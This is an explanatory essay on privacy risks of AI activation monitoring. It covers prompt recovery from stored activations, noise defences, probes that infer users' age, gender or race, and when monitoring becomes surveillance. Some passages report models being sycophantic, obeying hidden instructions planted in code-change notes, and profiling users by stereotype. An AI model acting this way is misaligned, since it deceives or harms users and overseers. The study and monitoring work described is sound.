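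This attacker trains a decoder on public text and activations from the original public model, without ever seeing the complete fine-tuned model. The decoder works on the fine-tuned model because fine-tuning changes the activations only moderately, and hardly at all in the early layers. For GPT2-XL, Dai and colleagues recovered 62% of the email addresses in a set of personal records, with every letter and digit in the right order. They also reconstructed most of the text they tested on Bloom-7B and Llama-3-8B. These were training texts rather than chatbot conversations, but an attack on conversations would also start from activations.

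### Which words an attacker recovers

A reconstruction with a few wrong words may still reveal everything that matters. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) examined where the errors fall, using ten-token prompts and the final-layer activations of GPT-2 Small. The method adjusts an artificial input vector until its activation matches the stored one, then looks for the real token. With up to 2,000 candidate tokens at each position, it recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly. With twice as many optimisation steps and up to 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5%.

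SIPIT remains the better attack. On the same 100 prompts, it recovered everything at 0.65 seconds per token, while the new method recovered 96% at about 31 seconds per token. The new method's most frequent errors were on "the", "and", "of" and commas, because the input vectors of very common words lie close together and are easy to confuse. It more reliably recovered names, numbers and technical terms, whose vectors are further apart.

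This is bad for privacy. If the same pattern held for "Dr Patel will discuss the HIV result on 12 May", an attacker would be more likely to fail to recover "the" or "on" than the name, the diagnosis or the date.

The attacker can also tell whether the recovery worked without seeing the original text. After choosing a token, the method runs it through the model and measures how far the result is from the stored activation. By the end of a prompt, the total mismatch for failed reconstructions was about ten orders of magnitude larger than for correct ones.

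Słowikowski and Majewski studied one small model with very short prompts, assumed the attacker had the model's weights, and did not test any defences. Their findings about common words may not hold for larger models, whose input vectors could be arranged differently.

### Noise and compression as defences

A provider could try to make recovery harder by altering the activations. Dong and colleagues tested four ways of doing this on Llama-3-8B, against the attack that does not need the weights. To measure how much the alterations reduced the model's performance, they tested the altered model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The unaltered model scored 0.65, and random guessing would score about 0.25.

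| Defence | MMLU score | Effect on recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation: storing the model's weights in 8 bits | 0.65 | None (F1 stayed at 89%) |
| Quantisation: storing the model's weights in 4 bits | 0.62 | Almost none (F1 stayed at 89%) |
| Dropout: setting 70% or more of each activation's numbers to zero | Close to guessing | Recovered text still broadly similar in meaning to the original |
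| Noisy embeddings: moderate noise on the input vectors | Below 0.4 | Almost none |
| Noisy embeddings: strong noise on the input vectors | Close to guessing | Attack failed |
| Differential privacy: noise on the activations, with ε = 5,000 | Slightly lower | Almost none |

Differential privacy adds enough random noise to limit what an observer can learn from any single input. The parameter ε sets the limit, and smaller values require more noise. At ε = 1, switching from one input to another can change the probability of any observed result by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. At ε = 5,000, the permitted factor is e⁵⁰⁰⁰, so the guarantee is practically meaningless. When Dong and colleagues lowered ε, the model became useless before the attack stopped working. Their other attack, which does use the weights, failed at every noise level they tried.

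In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) searched more systematically for a useful level of noise, testing 1,536 combinations of noise type, noise strength, model and layer. In each test, an attacker saw one noisy activation and had to pick the matching passage from a list of 50,000.

Bell counted a setting as moderately useful if the model still predicted the same next token at least half the time, and as moderately private if the attacker succeeded at most half the time. None of the 1,536 settings met both requirements, even with the usefulness requirement lowered to 20%.

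Bell concentrated one type of noise where it would confuse an attacker most for the least damage to the model's predictions. On Mistral-7B, a simple attacker identified only 7% of passages with this noise, compared with 93–95% with other types that did equal damage. But an attacker who knew how Bell had distributed the noise could ignore the affected directions and identified every passage. A provider's own staff would presumably know how the noise in their log was distributed.

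Bell also trained a decoder to rebuild 32-token passages from GPT-2 Small's activations for every token. The table shows how it performed on 500 passages.

| Noise | Passages recovered exactly | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 99.8% |
| Equal noise on every number | 22.6% | 95.3% |
| More noise on the numbers that matter least for the next token | 0% | 1.1% |

The last type protects the text, but only by making the activations much less useful to the model. A different architecture might avoid this trade-off. Bell trained small models that make their predictions from one narrow part of each activation, which leaves the rest free for noise. By the same measures, these models were moderately useful and moderately private, but they predicted text considerably worse than ordinary models of the same size.

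Both studies measure usefulness by what happens when the model continues computing with the altered activations. For a monitoring log, the provider could let the model use the original activations and add noise only to the stored copy, so users would still get normal answers. The noisy log would be less useful for training or checking probes, but neither study measured this loss. Heavy noise could therefore be more practical for logs than these results suggest.

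Encryption and access controls avoid the trade-off because they leave the activations intact and restrict who can read them. Dong and colleagues recommend confidential virtual machines, which shield data from whoever operates the hardware, such as a hosting company. This would not protect against an auditor or employee who has permission to open the log.

### Keeping less than the full activations

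Storing one activation per conversation reveals much less than storing them all. Bell trained a decoder on single last-token activations from GPT-2, and it recovered 7.8% of tokens and no complete passage. Better decoders may recover more, since the theorem implies that the activation almost always contains the information.

However, even a single activation is enough to check a guess. If an employer suspects that someone pasted a particular memo into a chatbot, anyone with the model's weights could run the memo through the model and compare the resulting activation with the logged one. A match would be strong evidence if the rest of the prompt was also known.

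The model's output also contains information about the prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the injectivity proof to next-token probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each token is to come next. Dong and colleagues ran two earlier attacks on short prompts to Llama-2. The one that used these probabilities recovered 25% of the prompts exactly, and the one that used only the model's replies recovered 16%.

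The method in *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) tries to reconstruct a user's prompt from a single reply, without access to the model's internals. It searches for prompts that would have led to a similar reply, so it may produce a plausible question that the user never asked.

A single probe score reveals far less than stored activations. A 32-bit number can take about 4.3 billion values, while GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 127 trillion three-token messages. One score therefore cannot identify an arbitrary three-token message, although it does reveal the probe's rating of the conversation.

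Storing a separate score for every token could be riskier. With the weights and the probe, an attacker could in principle use SIPIT's approach, trying each possible token and keeping those that produce the recorded score. Rounding scores to two decimal places would leave hundreds of candidates at many positions, though a language model could rule out most of them as implausible. None of these studies tested such an attack, but the possibility is a reason for operators to round or delete per-token scores.

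The table summarises what an attacker could recover from each kind of record.

| What the operator keeps | What researchers have recovered | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for every token | Exact prompts of up to 100 tokens on GPT-2 Small and 10 tokens on 7B and 8B models (Nikolaou and colleagues); most of a 4,112-token prompt on Llama-3-8B (Dong and colleagues) | The attacker has the weights |
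| Activations for every token | Most of the text of mental-health prompts on Llama-3-8B (Dong and colleagues) | The attacker lacks the weights but can collect activations for similar texts |
| Activations for every token, with heavy noise | 1.1% of tokens on GPT-2 Small (Bell) | The noise also makes the activations much less useful to the model |
| One last-token activation | 7.8% of tokens and no complete passage on GPT-2 Small (Bell) | An attacker with the weights can also check a guessed prompt |
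| Next-token probabilities | 25% of short prompts exactly on Llama-2 (Dong and colleagues) | The attacker has the full list of probabilities |
| The model's replies | 16% of short prompts exactly on Llama-2 (Dong and colleagues) | Other reconstructions may only resemble the prompt |
| One score per token | Not tested in these studies | Recovery may be possible with the weights, the probe and precise scores |
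| A single score | Not tested in these studies | Too little information to identify three arbitrary tokens |

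## Inferring who the user is from activations

A single stored activation may contain too little information to reconstruct what a user typed, but it can be enough to estimate the user's age, gender or income. Researchers call this attribute inference, and it doesn't require the user to have stated the attribute. Most readers would guess that someone who asks a chatbot about hip replacements, pensions and presents for grandchildren is older, and a probe can make a similar guess from the activations.

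The misuse monitors that companies have described look for harmful requests, not facts about the user. But a probe for the user's age works the same way as a probe for hacking, and an operator who has the activations needs only different labels to train the age probe.

### Training a probe to estimate a user's attributes

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues trained probes to estimate four attributes of a user from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open-weight chatbot from Meta. Much of the later research builds on their method.

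The researchers needed conversations labeled with the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They could not find a suitable set of real ones, so they asked GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to invent conversations, for example between an assistant and a male user, and to make sure each conversation reflected that attribute. This produced 13,900 conversations. Age had four categories, education and socioeconomic status had three each, and gender had two. The researchers dropped a non-binary category, partly because the invented conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

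To estimate a user's age, the researchers added the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is" after the user's last message and ran the whole text through the model. They gave the last token's activation, a vector of 5,120 numbers, to four linear probes, one for each age group. If the scores were 0.02 for "child", 0.10 for "adolescent", 0.91 for "adult" and 0.15 for "older adult", the estimate would be "adult".

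The researchers trained probes at every layer on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the other 20%. At the best layer, accuracy ranged from 0.94 for gender to 0.98 for age. These figures are slightly high because the researchers used the same 20% to pick the best layer and to measure its accuracy.

A second set of probes omitted the unfinished sentence and used the activation at the last token of the user's message. These were slightly less accurate, at 0.91 to 0.96, but would suit a monitor better because the model computes that activation anyway to answer.

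Chen and colleagues also used the second set of probes to test whether these activations affect what the model writes. They added a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations in ten layers, which pushed the model towards treating the user as, for example, poorer. When a user asked about transport to Hawaii, the model normally suggested direct and connecting flights. After a push towards low socioeconomic status, it replied that there were no direct flights. Across 30 questions per attribute, GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the user categories at least 93% of the time.

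### A dashboard for users

The researchers then built a dashboard that showed the estimates beside the chat window and let users change them. Nineteen people tried it while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were correct 78% of the time on average.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the participants were so similar. All 19 had a college degree, 11 were women, and all belonged in the "adult" age group unless one of the two over 35 was also over 64. Someone who guessed "adult, college-educated, female" for everyone would have been right about 86% of the time across the three attributes. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well the probes would work on a more varied public.

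Averaged over all turns, the estimates were also correct more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, although he had said nothing about his gender. When he set his socioeconomic status to "low", the chatbot cut his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days.

Seven participants worried about privacy, and some of them thought companies might use the estimates for targeted advertising. Five were uncomfortable seeing the estimates. But one participant said that if the chatbot was going to make these estimates anyway, she would rather see them and be able to adjust them.

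### How stereotypes affect the estimates

In the conversations that Chen and colleagues used, an invented user might reveal her gender by stating it or by talking about stereotypically female interests. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, separated these two kinds of cue by building 14,000 conversations from templates, which let them control whether the user stated an attribute and whether the topics matched a stereotype. For example, a user might mention either bread, which the researchers treated as neutral, or miso soup, which they treated as stereotypically Asian, and then ask for other foods to try.

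The researchers trained their probes only on the user's introduction, such as "Hello, I am a 16-year-old", and included a "no information" category for introductions that revealed nothing. The training data therefore contained no stereotypes. They then applied the probes to three open-weight models after up to six more rounds of conversation.

None of the users had stated a race, but for Google's Gemma 2 9B, the probe estimated that the user was Asian in 98.8% of the conversations with stereotypically Asian topics and 7.4% of the neutral ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

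Stating the attribute helped, but did not always prevent errors. When users gave their gender and then talked about interests stereotypical of a different gender, the probe for Llama assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases. In neutral conversations, the age probes for both Gemma and Llama drifted towards "child" as the conversation went on, even though the user had revealed nothing about their age.

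A user would have learned little of this by asking the chatbot directly. When simulated users asked questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. Indirect requests revealed more. After a conversation about stereotypically Asian interests, a user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from their own culture, and Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

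The researchers tried to correct the activations by pushing them towards "no information". This did not work well, and the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often when answering indirect questions. Pushing the activations towards an attribute the user had stated was much more effective. On this evidence, it is easier to make a model follow what users say about themselves than to stop it from inferring attributes they haven't stated.

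### Asking new questions of stored activations

An operator who wants to know a user's religion as well as their age needs a second probe, with its own labelled examples. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) removed this restriction by training a language model, the decoder, to answer open-ended questions about activations in plain language, a task they called LatentQA. They trained it on activations paired with questions and answers. An operator can then give the decoder an activation and ask any question about it.

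Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, applied this to users in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*. Their decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. Its input begins with a row of question marks, whose vectors the software replaces with the stored activations. A question in ordinary text follows, such as what nationality the model has inferred for the user.

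The training examples covered up to 80 attributes, from exercise habits to marital status. In each example, the attribute could be learned from a system prompt (hidden instructions that come before the user's message), and the user then asked a question that did not reveal it. In one example, the system prompt included the fact that the user exercised a few times a month, and the user asked how many calories to eat per day. The decoder received only the activations from the user's question.

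The question about calories doesn't mention how often the person exercises, but its activations contain that information because attention brought it in from the earlier text. An operator who stored activations only from harmless-looking messages could therefore still be keeping facts from elsewhere in the conversation.

The researchers also tested decoders on attributes left out of training, including gender, age group and religious affiliation. For real conversations, they used PRISM, a public dataset whose participants had filled in a survey about themselves. With Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder matched the user's stated gender 61% of the time. When asked directly, the model matched it 56% of the time. Guessing at random between male and female would be right for about half of the users who gave one of those answers.

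Llama-3.1-70B did no better. Its decoder was right 47% of the time, while asking the model directly gave the correct answer 26% of the time in free text and 6% in multiple choice. So the decoder was more accurate than asking the chatbot, but neither reliably identified a real person's gender from an ordinary conversation.

*Activation Oracles* extends LatentQA to a wider range of training tasks and questions. In one test, the decoder had to identify a secret word from the activations of a model that had learned to give hints about the word without saying it.

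With these decoders, people can use stored activations to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the conversation took place, which they could not do with a misuse probe's score. A provider might keep activations in January to investigate hacking, and an employee with access might use them in June to try to find out which users were pregnant. The answers would often be wrong, but someone could later apply better decoders to the same log.

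Compressing activations may not prevent a decoder from inferring who the user is. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Transluce, describes an encoder that reduces each token's activation to its 16 most active "concepts" from a dictionary of 32,768. A decoder then uses these concepts to answer a question that the encoder has not seen. The researchers left questions about gender and age out of the decoder's question-answering training, but it answered them about as well as a LatentQA decoder that read the full activations.

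Storing the 16 concepts and their strengths would take about 64 bytes per token, compared with 8,192 bytes for the original activation at two bytes per number. This would largely remove the high storage cost that discourages operators from keeping complete activation logs.

The concepts also have descriptions, written by another language model, that can mislead people who read them. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the system prompt implied that the user was male, and the active concepts included one for the name "Jeff" and one for "Luis". The decoder could use these as signs of a male user, but a person who read the record might conclude that the user was called Jeff.

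### Comparing probes with word counts

A probe that estimates a user's age with 98% accuracy seems to show that the model has inferred the user's age. Chen and colleagues drew this conclusion, noting that accuracy generally rose in deeper layers, which suggested that the probes were not just detecting the conversation's wording.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this without the language model. Garg counted the words, word pairs and short letter sequences in each of the same invented conversations, giving less weight to those that were common across conversations. A simple linear classifier then estimated the user's attributes from these counts. The table compares the classifier's accuracy with that of the probes.

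| Attribute | Word and letter counts | Probe with the added sentence | Probe on the user's message | Counts, trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | No data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The counts did about as well as the probes with the added sentence, and slightly better than the probes without it. The counts did equally well on the user's messages alone, so the clues were in the invented user's messages rather than the assistant's replies. A high probe score on these conversations is therefore no evidence that the model computed anything about the user beyond what is obvious from the wording.

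The last column suggests that some of the clues had nothing to do with the user. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell. The classifier had partly learned how GPT-3.5 writes when it imitates a woman or a teenager. GPT-4 guessed the ages without training on the labels and matched them only 88% of the time. This is consistent with Garg's explanation, though GPT-4 may have drawn the line between children and adolescents in a different place.

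To show how much a probe adds, Garg measures how far it closes the gap between the counts and a perfect score:

U = (probe − counts) / (1 − counts)

For gender, this gives (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92), or about a quarter of the gap. For education, the value is negative. Garg puts little weight on these values because the gaps are so small that a difference of one or two points changes the values greatly.

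The same method supports some other claims about what models represent. Earlier researchers had trained probes to predict a named place's location from Llama-2's activations. The spelling of the names alone explained 61% of the variation in location. The probe for the largest model explained 91%, accounting for about three-quarters of what spelling had left unexplained. The model's activations therefore contain information about location beyond what spelling provides.

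Garg is cautious about what the comparison implies for users. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the conversations to reveal the attribute, so the comparison cannot show whether the model represents its user. It also doesn't undermine the Hawaii experiment, where changing the activations changed the answer, so the model's replies do depend on something in that part of the activations. But changing the activations with a probe's weights does not show that the model would treat a real user who seemed poor in the same way. The K-pop story is better evidence of that, because the researchers changed only the conversation.

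Probes can also fail when they move from invented conversations to real ones. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on 15,000 short prompts, each with an explicit cue about the user followed by an unrelated task. On similar prompts, the probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 for three models, on a measure that weights each category equally and has a maximum of 1. On natural conversations, they scored 0.39 to 0.43.

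Probes trained on natural conversations did better there, scoring 0.70 to 0.72. Nobody knew the real users' attributes, so in both cases the researchers treated the model's own answer to a multiple-choice question about the user as correct. The scores therefore measure how well a probe predicts the model's guess, not how often that guess is right.

### What the text already reveals

A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what any probe or decoder can learn about a user. Let A be a fact about the user, T the text that the model processed and H the activations that it computed. Then:

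I(A; H) ≤ I(A; T)

I stands for mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that activations cannot reveal more about the user than the text does.

The proof takes two lines. The information in the text and activations together can be split up in two ways:

I(A; T, H) = I(A; T) + I(A; H | T)

I(A; T, H) = I(A; H) + I(A; T | H)

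The text is the only information about the user that the model has when it computes the activations. Someone who has the text therefore learns nothing more about the user from the activations, so the last term in the first line is zero. The last term in the second line cannot be negative. So I(A; H) is at most I(A; T).

Suppose half of a service's users are over 50, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given user is. Suppose also that a perfect reader of any conversation would always be 80% confident of the answer. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.72 bits, so the text reveals about 0.28 bits. No probe on the activations can extract more than that, or be right more than 80% of the time, however large the model is.

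Here "the text" means everything the model processed, including the system prompt, uploaded files and any notes from earlier conversations. Someone who reads the model's activations may therefore learn more than someone who sees only the latest message.

Different prompts almost never produce the same activations, so the two sides of the inequality are practically equal when the log records every activation without rounding.

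Personal facts may be easier to extract from a model's activations than from the text, because a simple text classifier may miss facts that require outside knowledge. If a user names a medicine, a classifier based on word counts can link it to an illness only if its training examples included that name. A language model's training data has usually covered the medicine already, so its activations may encode the illness in a form that a small probe can detect. Garg's result on place names shows this for locations, but it has yet to be tested for diagnoses or religions in real conversations.

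Garg's comparison is a serious problem for research on how models work, because it removes the main evidence that probe accuracy offered for thinking a model represents its user. But a user whose age someone has correctly estimated is no better off if the estimate came from word counts rather than activations. If anything, the result shows that an operator who has users' conversations needs little equipment to profile them.

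An operator who wants to prevent profiling therefore has to protect the text as well as the activations. If the operator removes names and diagnoses from the text after computing the activations, the activations still reflect the removed details. Running the redacted text through the model again would avoid this.

### True facts, wrong guesses and the model's beliefs

An accurate estimate about a user can still harm them. If a manager learns from an activation log that an employee is pregnant, the disclosure causes the harm, whether the employee stated it or a probe inferred it. Restricting access and deleting records both help against this kind of harm. *Language Models Model Us* raises the more general objection that people may not want the models they use to routinely infer their gender, ethnicity or personal beliefs.

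A wrong guess does damage when somebody acts on it. An insurer that bought a profile might charge a healthy person more, and that person could not correct an entry they had never seen. Such errors would be common. If each estimate of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time and the errors were independent, all three would be right for only 47% of people. More accurate probes would reduce this harm but increase the harm from revealing accurate information.

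Some wrong guesses may come from a model's default assumptions about users. Holmov and colleagues averaged the compressed activations from all their test conversations to find the user that each model assumes by default. For all three models, this was a middle-income European man with no political leanings, although the only confident estimate was that he had good intentions. A record that describes someone as a middle-income European man might therefore reflect the model's default more than anything that person wrote. The researchers warn against using their method to profile people or make decisions about individuals.

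The third possibility is that the record accurately shows what the model assumed about the user, but the assumption is wrong. Choi and colleagues call the attribute implied by a model's own answers its "revealed belief". To find it, they asked Llama-3.1-8B to write an obituary and a Wikipedia-style fact box about the user, and kept only the conversations where both gave the same gender. The decoder matched this revealed belief 73% of the time and the user's true gender 61% of the time.

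The dashboard was wrong about the man who kept getting suggestions for dresses, but it correctly showed why the chatbot was answering as it did. Seeing the estimate helped him. Deleting logs would not have, because this kind of harm happens in the reply and can occur without any record.

Such beliefs can also come from faults in a model's training. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated its activations into text for one conversation in which it had replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne". They found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. A log of those descriptions would have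 contained the claim that the user was a native Russian speaker because of a mistake in Anthropic's training data.

In this example, the researchers might have taken much longer to find the fault if they had not read what the model assumed about its users. But an operator can build user profiles with the same tool that an auditor uses to detect unfair treatment, so rules about monitoring have to cover its purpose and who has access, as well as the technique. They also have to settle whether a guess about a user's health or religion deserves the same legal protection as a fact the user stated.

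### What ChatGPT's memory stored

Chatbots already keep inferences about their users as written notes. ChatGPT's memory feature saves short notes from conversations for later use. A study for the ACM Web Conference 2026 examined 2,050 of these notes from 65 users in the European Union, according to the Ukrainian news report *Невидиме стеження у чатах* ("Invisible surveillance in chats", InternetUA, 2026).

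ChatGPT had created 96% of the notes during ordinary conversation, without a request from the user. By the researchers' count, about 28% contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 52% contained psychological assessments or observations about the user. Each person had about 32 notes on average, about 16 of them psychological.

Some of ChatGPT's notes about users were guesses. InternetUA reports that when a user asked for bands similar to Nirvana, ChatGPT saved a note that the user liked Nirvana. The note is probably right, but the user might have been looking for a present for someone else.

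These notes came from text, not a probe, so most of what people fear from activation monitoring can happen without it. The notes are better for users than a probe's estimate because they are in plain language and users can switch the feature off. A probe's estimate is a number in the operator's log, and users who do not know the probe exists cannot object to it.

One kind of record can also affect the other. If the software adds a saved note to the start of a later conversation, the model computes its activations from both the note and the new message. A wrong guess in the note about someone's taste in music, or their mental health, could then affect a probe's scores months later, in a conversation about something else.

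## Whether the model can be watched without watching the user

A provider can sometimes check how its model behaves without learning anything about the people who use it. Whether it does so depends on what the probe detects and what happens to the score afterwards. Four questions help to decide whether a monitor amounts to surveillance of a user:

- Does the signal describe a person?
- Can anyone link it to that person's identity?
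- Does anyone keep it?
- Does anyone use it to act on that person?

Each yes to these questions brings the monitor closer to surveillance. Monitoring can be surveillance even if no employee ever opens a conversation, because software that suspends accounts automatically still acts on people.

### Applying the tests to three probes

Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that it has sent a refund request when it has not. A probe for deception detects this, and the software stops the reply. The provider needs to know how often its model lies, but not who the customer was. The provider can add one to a daily count and delete the score, so the answer to all four questions is no.

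Such probes exist, at least in research. Khatri lists earlier work in which probes detected whether a model treats a statement as true and whether it is a "sleeper agent", a model with hidden harmful behaviour that a particular trigger sets off.

Probes for cyber misuse or for the user's distress or age are different because they are designed to detect something about the user. The table shows how an operator would typically use each kind.

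| Question | Deception by the model | Cyber misuse | The user's distress or age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it describe a person? | No, it describes the model's reply | Yes, it describes what the user asked for | Yes |
| Can anyone link it to an identity? | Not if the operator leaves out the account | Yes, if the operator wants to find repeat offenders | Yes, if it changes the settings of an account |
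| Does anyone keep it? | A daily count is enough | Often, as a flag | Not necessarily beyond the conversation |
| Does anyone use it to act on the person? | No, the operator stops the reply or retrains the model | Yes, by refusing requests or suspending the account | Yes, by changing the replies or restricting features |

Acting on someone can also help them. If a chatbot scores a user as distressed, adds a helpline number to its reply and deletes the score, it has acted on the user without keeping anything. An age estimate that restricts an account for months meets all four tests.

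Even a probe for the model's behaviour can reveal something about the user. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors to detect sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give the answer a user wants. The model read stories from online forums whose writers asked whether they had been in the wrong. It judged each story with a neutral prompt and again with a hint about the preferred answer. The researchers labelled the model sycophantic (y = 1) by this rule:

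y = 1 if q_c ≠ q\* and q = q\*

Here q\* is the hinted answer, q_c is the model's answer without the hint, and q is its answer with the hint. The label describes the model, but if a provider logged "gave in to the user's hint" beside an account name, the entry would also show that the user had pressed for a particular answer, in this case about a personal quarrel.

In one test from the same paper, the model reviews proposed changes to software. Some changes came with notes containing a hidden instruction to accept them, and the monitor had to detect when the model had obeyed. A flag from such a monitor would point to whoever wrote the notes, who might never have used the model. A provider that wants to monitor only its model therefore has to choose carefully what it records with the flag.

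### The case that probes protect privacy

One argument for automated monitoring is that it spares users from having people read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Clio* for a tool that Anthropic built to find patterns in the text of conversations. They point out that the tool lets the company learn how people use Claude without employees reading raw conversations, some of which would distress them. The argument is stronger for a probe because its output is a number, which reveals less than a written summary.

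Probes also have a narrow output. If someone discusses a divorce and then asks about a computer virus, an employee who sees only a cyber-misuse score of 0.93 learns nothing about the divorce. A probe can also reduce the number of conversations that get further review. Anthropic's probe, for example, passed about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier.

A probe can even help keep personal information from reaching other systems. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that the interpretability company Goodfire built to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. The aim was to filter out these details before further processing.

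The probes read the activations of a separate small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the model that answers users. A sparse autoencoder first splits each activation into features, and a classifier then labels each token as one of the four types of personal information or as none of them. Goodfire trained the classifiers entirely on invented messages to avoid using real people's details. The best probe reached an F1 score of 96%, while the same small model reached only 51% when asked to find the personal information itself. Goodfire says the probes cost between a tenth and a five-hundredth as much as large language models with comparable accuracy.

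These figures come from the vendor. An even smaller text classifier that Goodfire had fine-tuned for the task found as many of the personal details as the probes did when only exact matches counted, and more when partial matches counted too. Still, Rakuten deployed the probes, and in this case reading activations did reduce the amount of personal data that later systems received.

The strength of the whole argument depends on what the probe is compared with. A provider that gave up its misuse probe would probably run a text monitor on every conversation instead, leaving users with less privacy. Compared with no monitoring, a probe can only reduce their privacy, unless its purpose is to remove personal details.

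### The case that they do not

The main objection is that a probe checks every user. Tamkin and colleagues note that people send millions of messages a day, far more than any team of employees could read. This used to protect most users by accident, but software can now check every message. They estimate that using Clio to analyse 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. A linear probe costs much less. Rakuten's probes were meant to run on every interaction with its agents.

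People may still read some conversations when probes are used. When Clio finds a suspicious group of conversations, a small number of authorised employees on Anthropic's Trust and Safety team can read the flagged ones. A flag from an activation monitor can lead to the same kind of review, and most flags for rare kinds of misuse are wrong.

An operator can also change what it monitors without users noticing. Goodfire presents this flexibility as an advantage, because once a company runs one probe on a model, it can add many more at almost no extra cost. In the software that Khatri describes, a short configuration file lists the layers to read and the probe that receives their activations. An operator could replace a probe that detects hacking with one that detects pregnancy by training the new probe and editing that file, and the chatbot would look the same to its users.

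The file also makes oversight easier. Khatri wanted people to be able to review a record of what the software captures separately from the code. An auditor who reads the file can see which probes should be running, but still has to confirm that the server uses that version of the file and that a probe called "hacking" detects hacking.

Stored data creates a similar problem, because someone can apply a new probe to old activations. Deleting the activations prevents this only if the text is deleted too. Oldfield and colleagues reconstructed the activations from past conversations by running the same text through the model again, and monitors trained on the reconstructions performed almost identically to monitors trained on the originals.

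Small changes to the replayed text made little difference either. On Qwen3-14B, monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 with the original conversation and 0.95 with the same words in a single message. Paraphrasing the conversation reduced the AUROC to 0.88. A promise to delete activations therefore gives users little protection if the provider keeps the text.

The people who build these tools acknowledge some of the risks. Khatri warns that reading a model's internal state raises different privacy questions from logging text. Tamkin and colleagues accept that users may find Clio invasive and that some uses of such a tool could interfere with civil liberties. They consulted civil society groups while developing Clio, which does not support analysis by location.

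Supporters mostly compare a particular probe with a system that reads text, while the objections mostly concern what the operator could later do with the same equipment. The probe therefore benefits privacy only if something prevents the operator from secretly changing it or the way its scores are used.

### When reuse breaks the original terms

Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain would probably accept an automatic check that the answer is safe, but would probably object if an insurer received the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains the difference. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argues that people should gather and pass on information only in ways that suit the context it came from.

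*Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005) explains the theory of contextual integrity with the example of a doctor who asks colleagues for help with a diagnosis. The doctor may share the patient's symptoms and family history, but not the patient's name. According to *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the theory has become a dominant one, perhaps the dominant one, among policy-oriented privacy scholars in law and computer science.

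The theory describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it passes. For the chest-pain question, the provider's software sends a "high-stakes" score about the user to the safety team, on condition that the team uses it to prevent a harmful answer. The table shows what changes when the provider uses that score for something else.

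| Reuse of the score | What changes | Does it break the original terms? |
|---|---|---|
| The safety team checks whether the probe was right | Nothing important | No |
| The provider publishes the share of all conversations that were high-stakes | The recipient, and the type of information, which is now a total | Probably not |
| The provider trains a new product on the flagged conversation | The purpose | Yes, unless the user agreed to this |
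| The advertising team shows the user heart medicines | The recipient and the purpose | Yes |
| The user's employer receives the flag | The recipient and probably the purpose | Yes, unless the user knew and accepted this |

Real cases can be harder to judge. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups study conversations with Claude through Clio, which it had renamed Anthropic Insights. One of them, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time the coding tool Claude Code saves people. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that these conversations came from users who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models.

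Measuring productivity for an outside organisation differs slightly from improving a model. But the type of information changed too, because METR received only categories and totals. That makes the reuse much easier to defend than if METR had received the conversations.

Information also moved from research to enforcement. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) states that if a study reveals groups of conversations that break Anthropic's rules, the company passes the aggregate results to its Safeguards team. The team cannot identify an offender from aggregate results, but it can use them to decide where to look. Anthropic's disclosure of this practice matters under contextual integrity because people's expectations are part of the context.

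The theory provides reasons for a judgement, but others have to write the detailed rules. Nissenbaum describes a similar purpose in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, which discusses the Privacy Bill of Rights that the Obama White House published in 2012. Her main aim in the paper is to explain the reasoning behind privacy rules.

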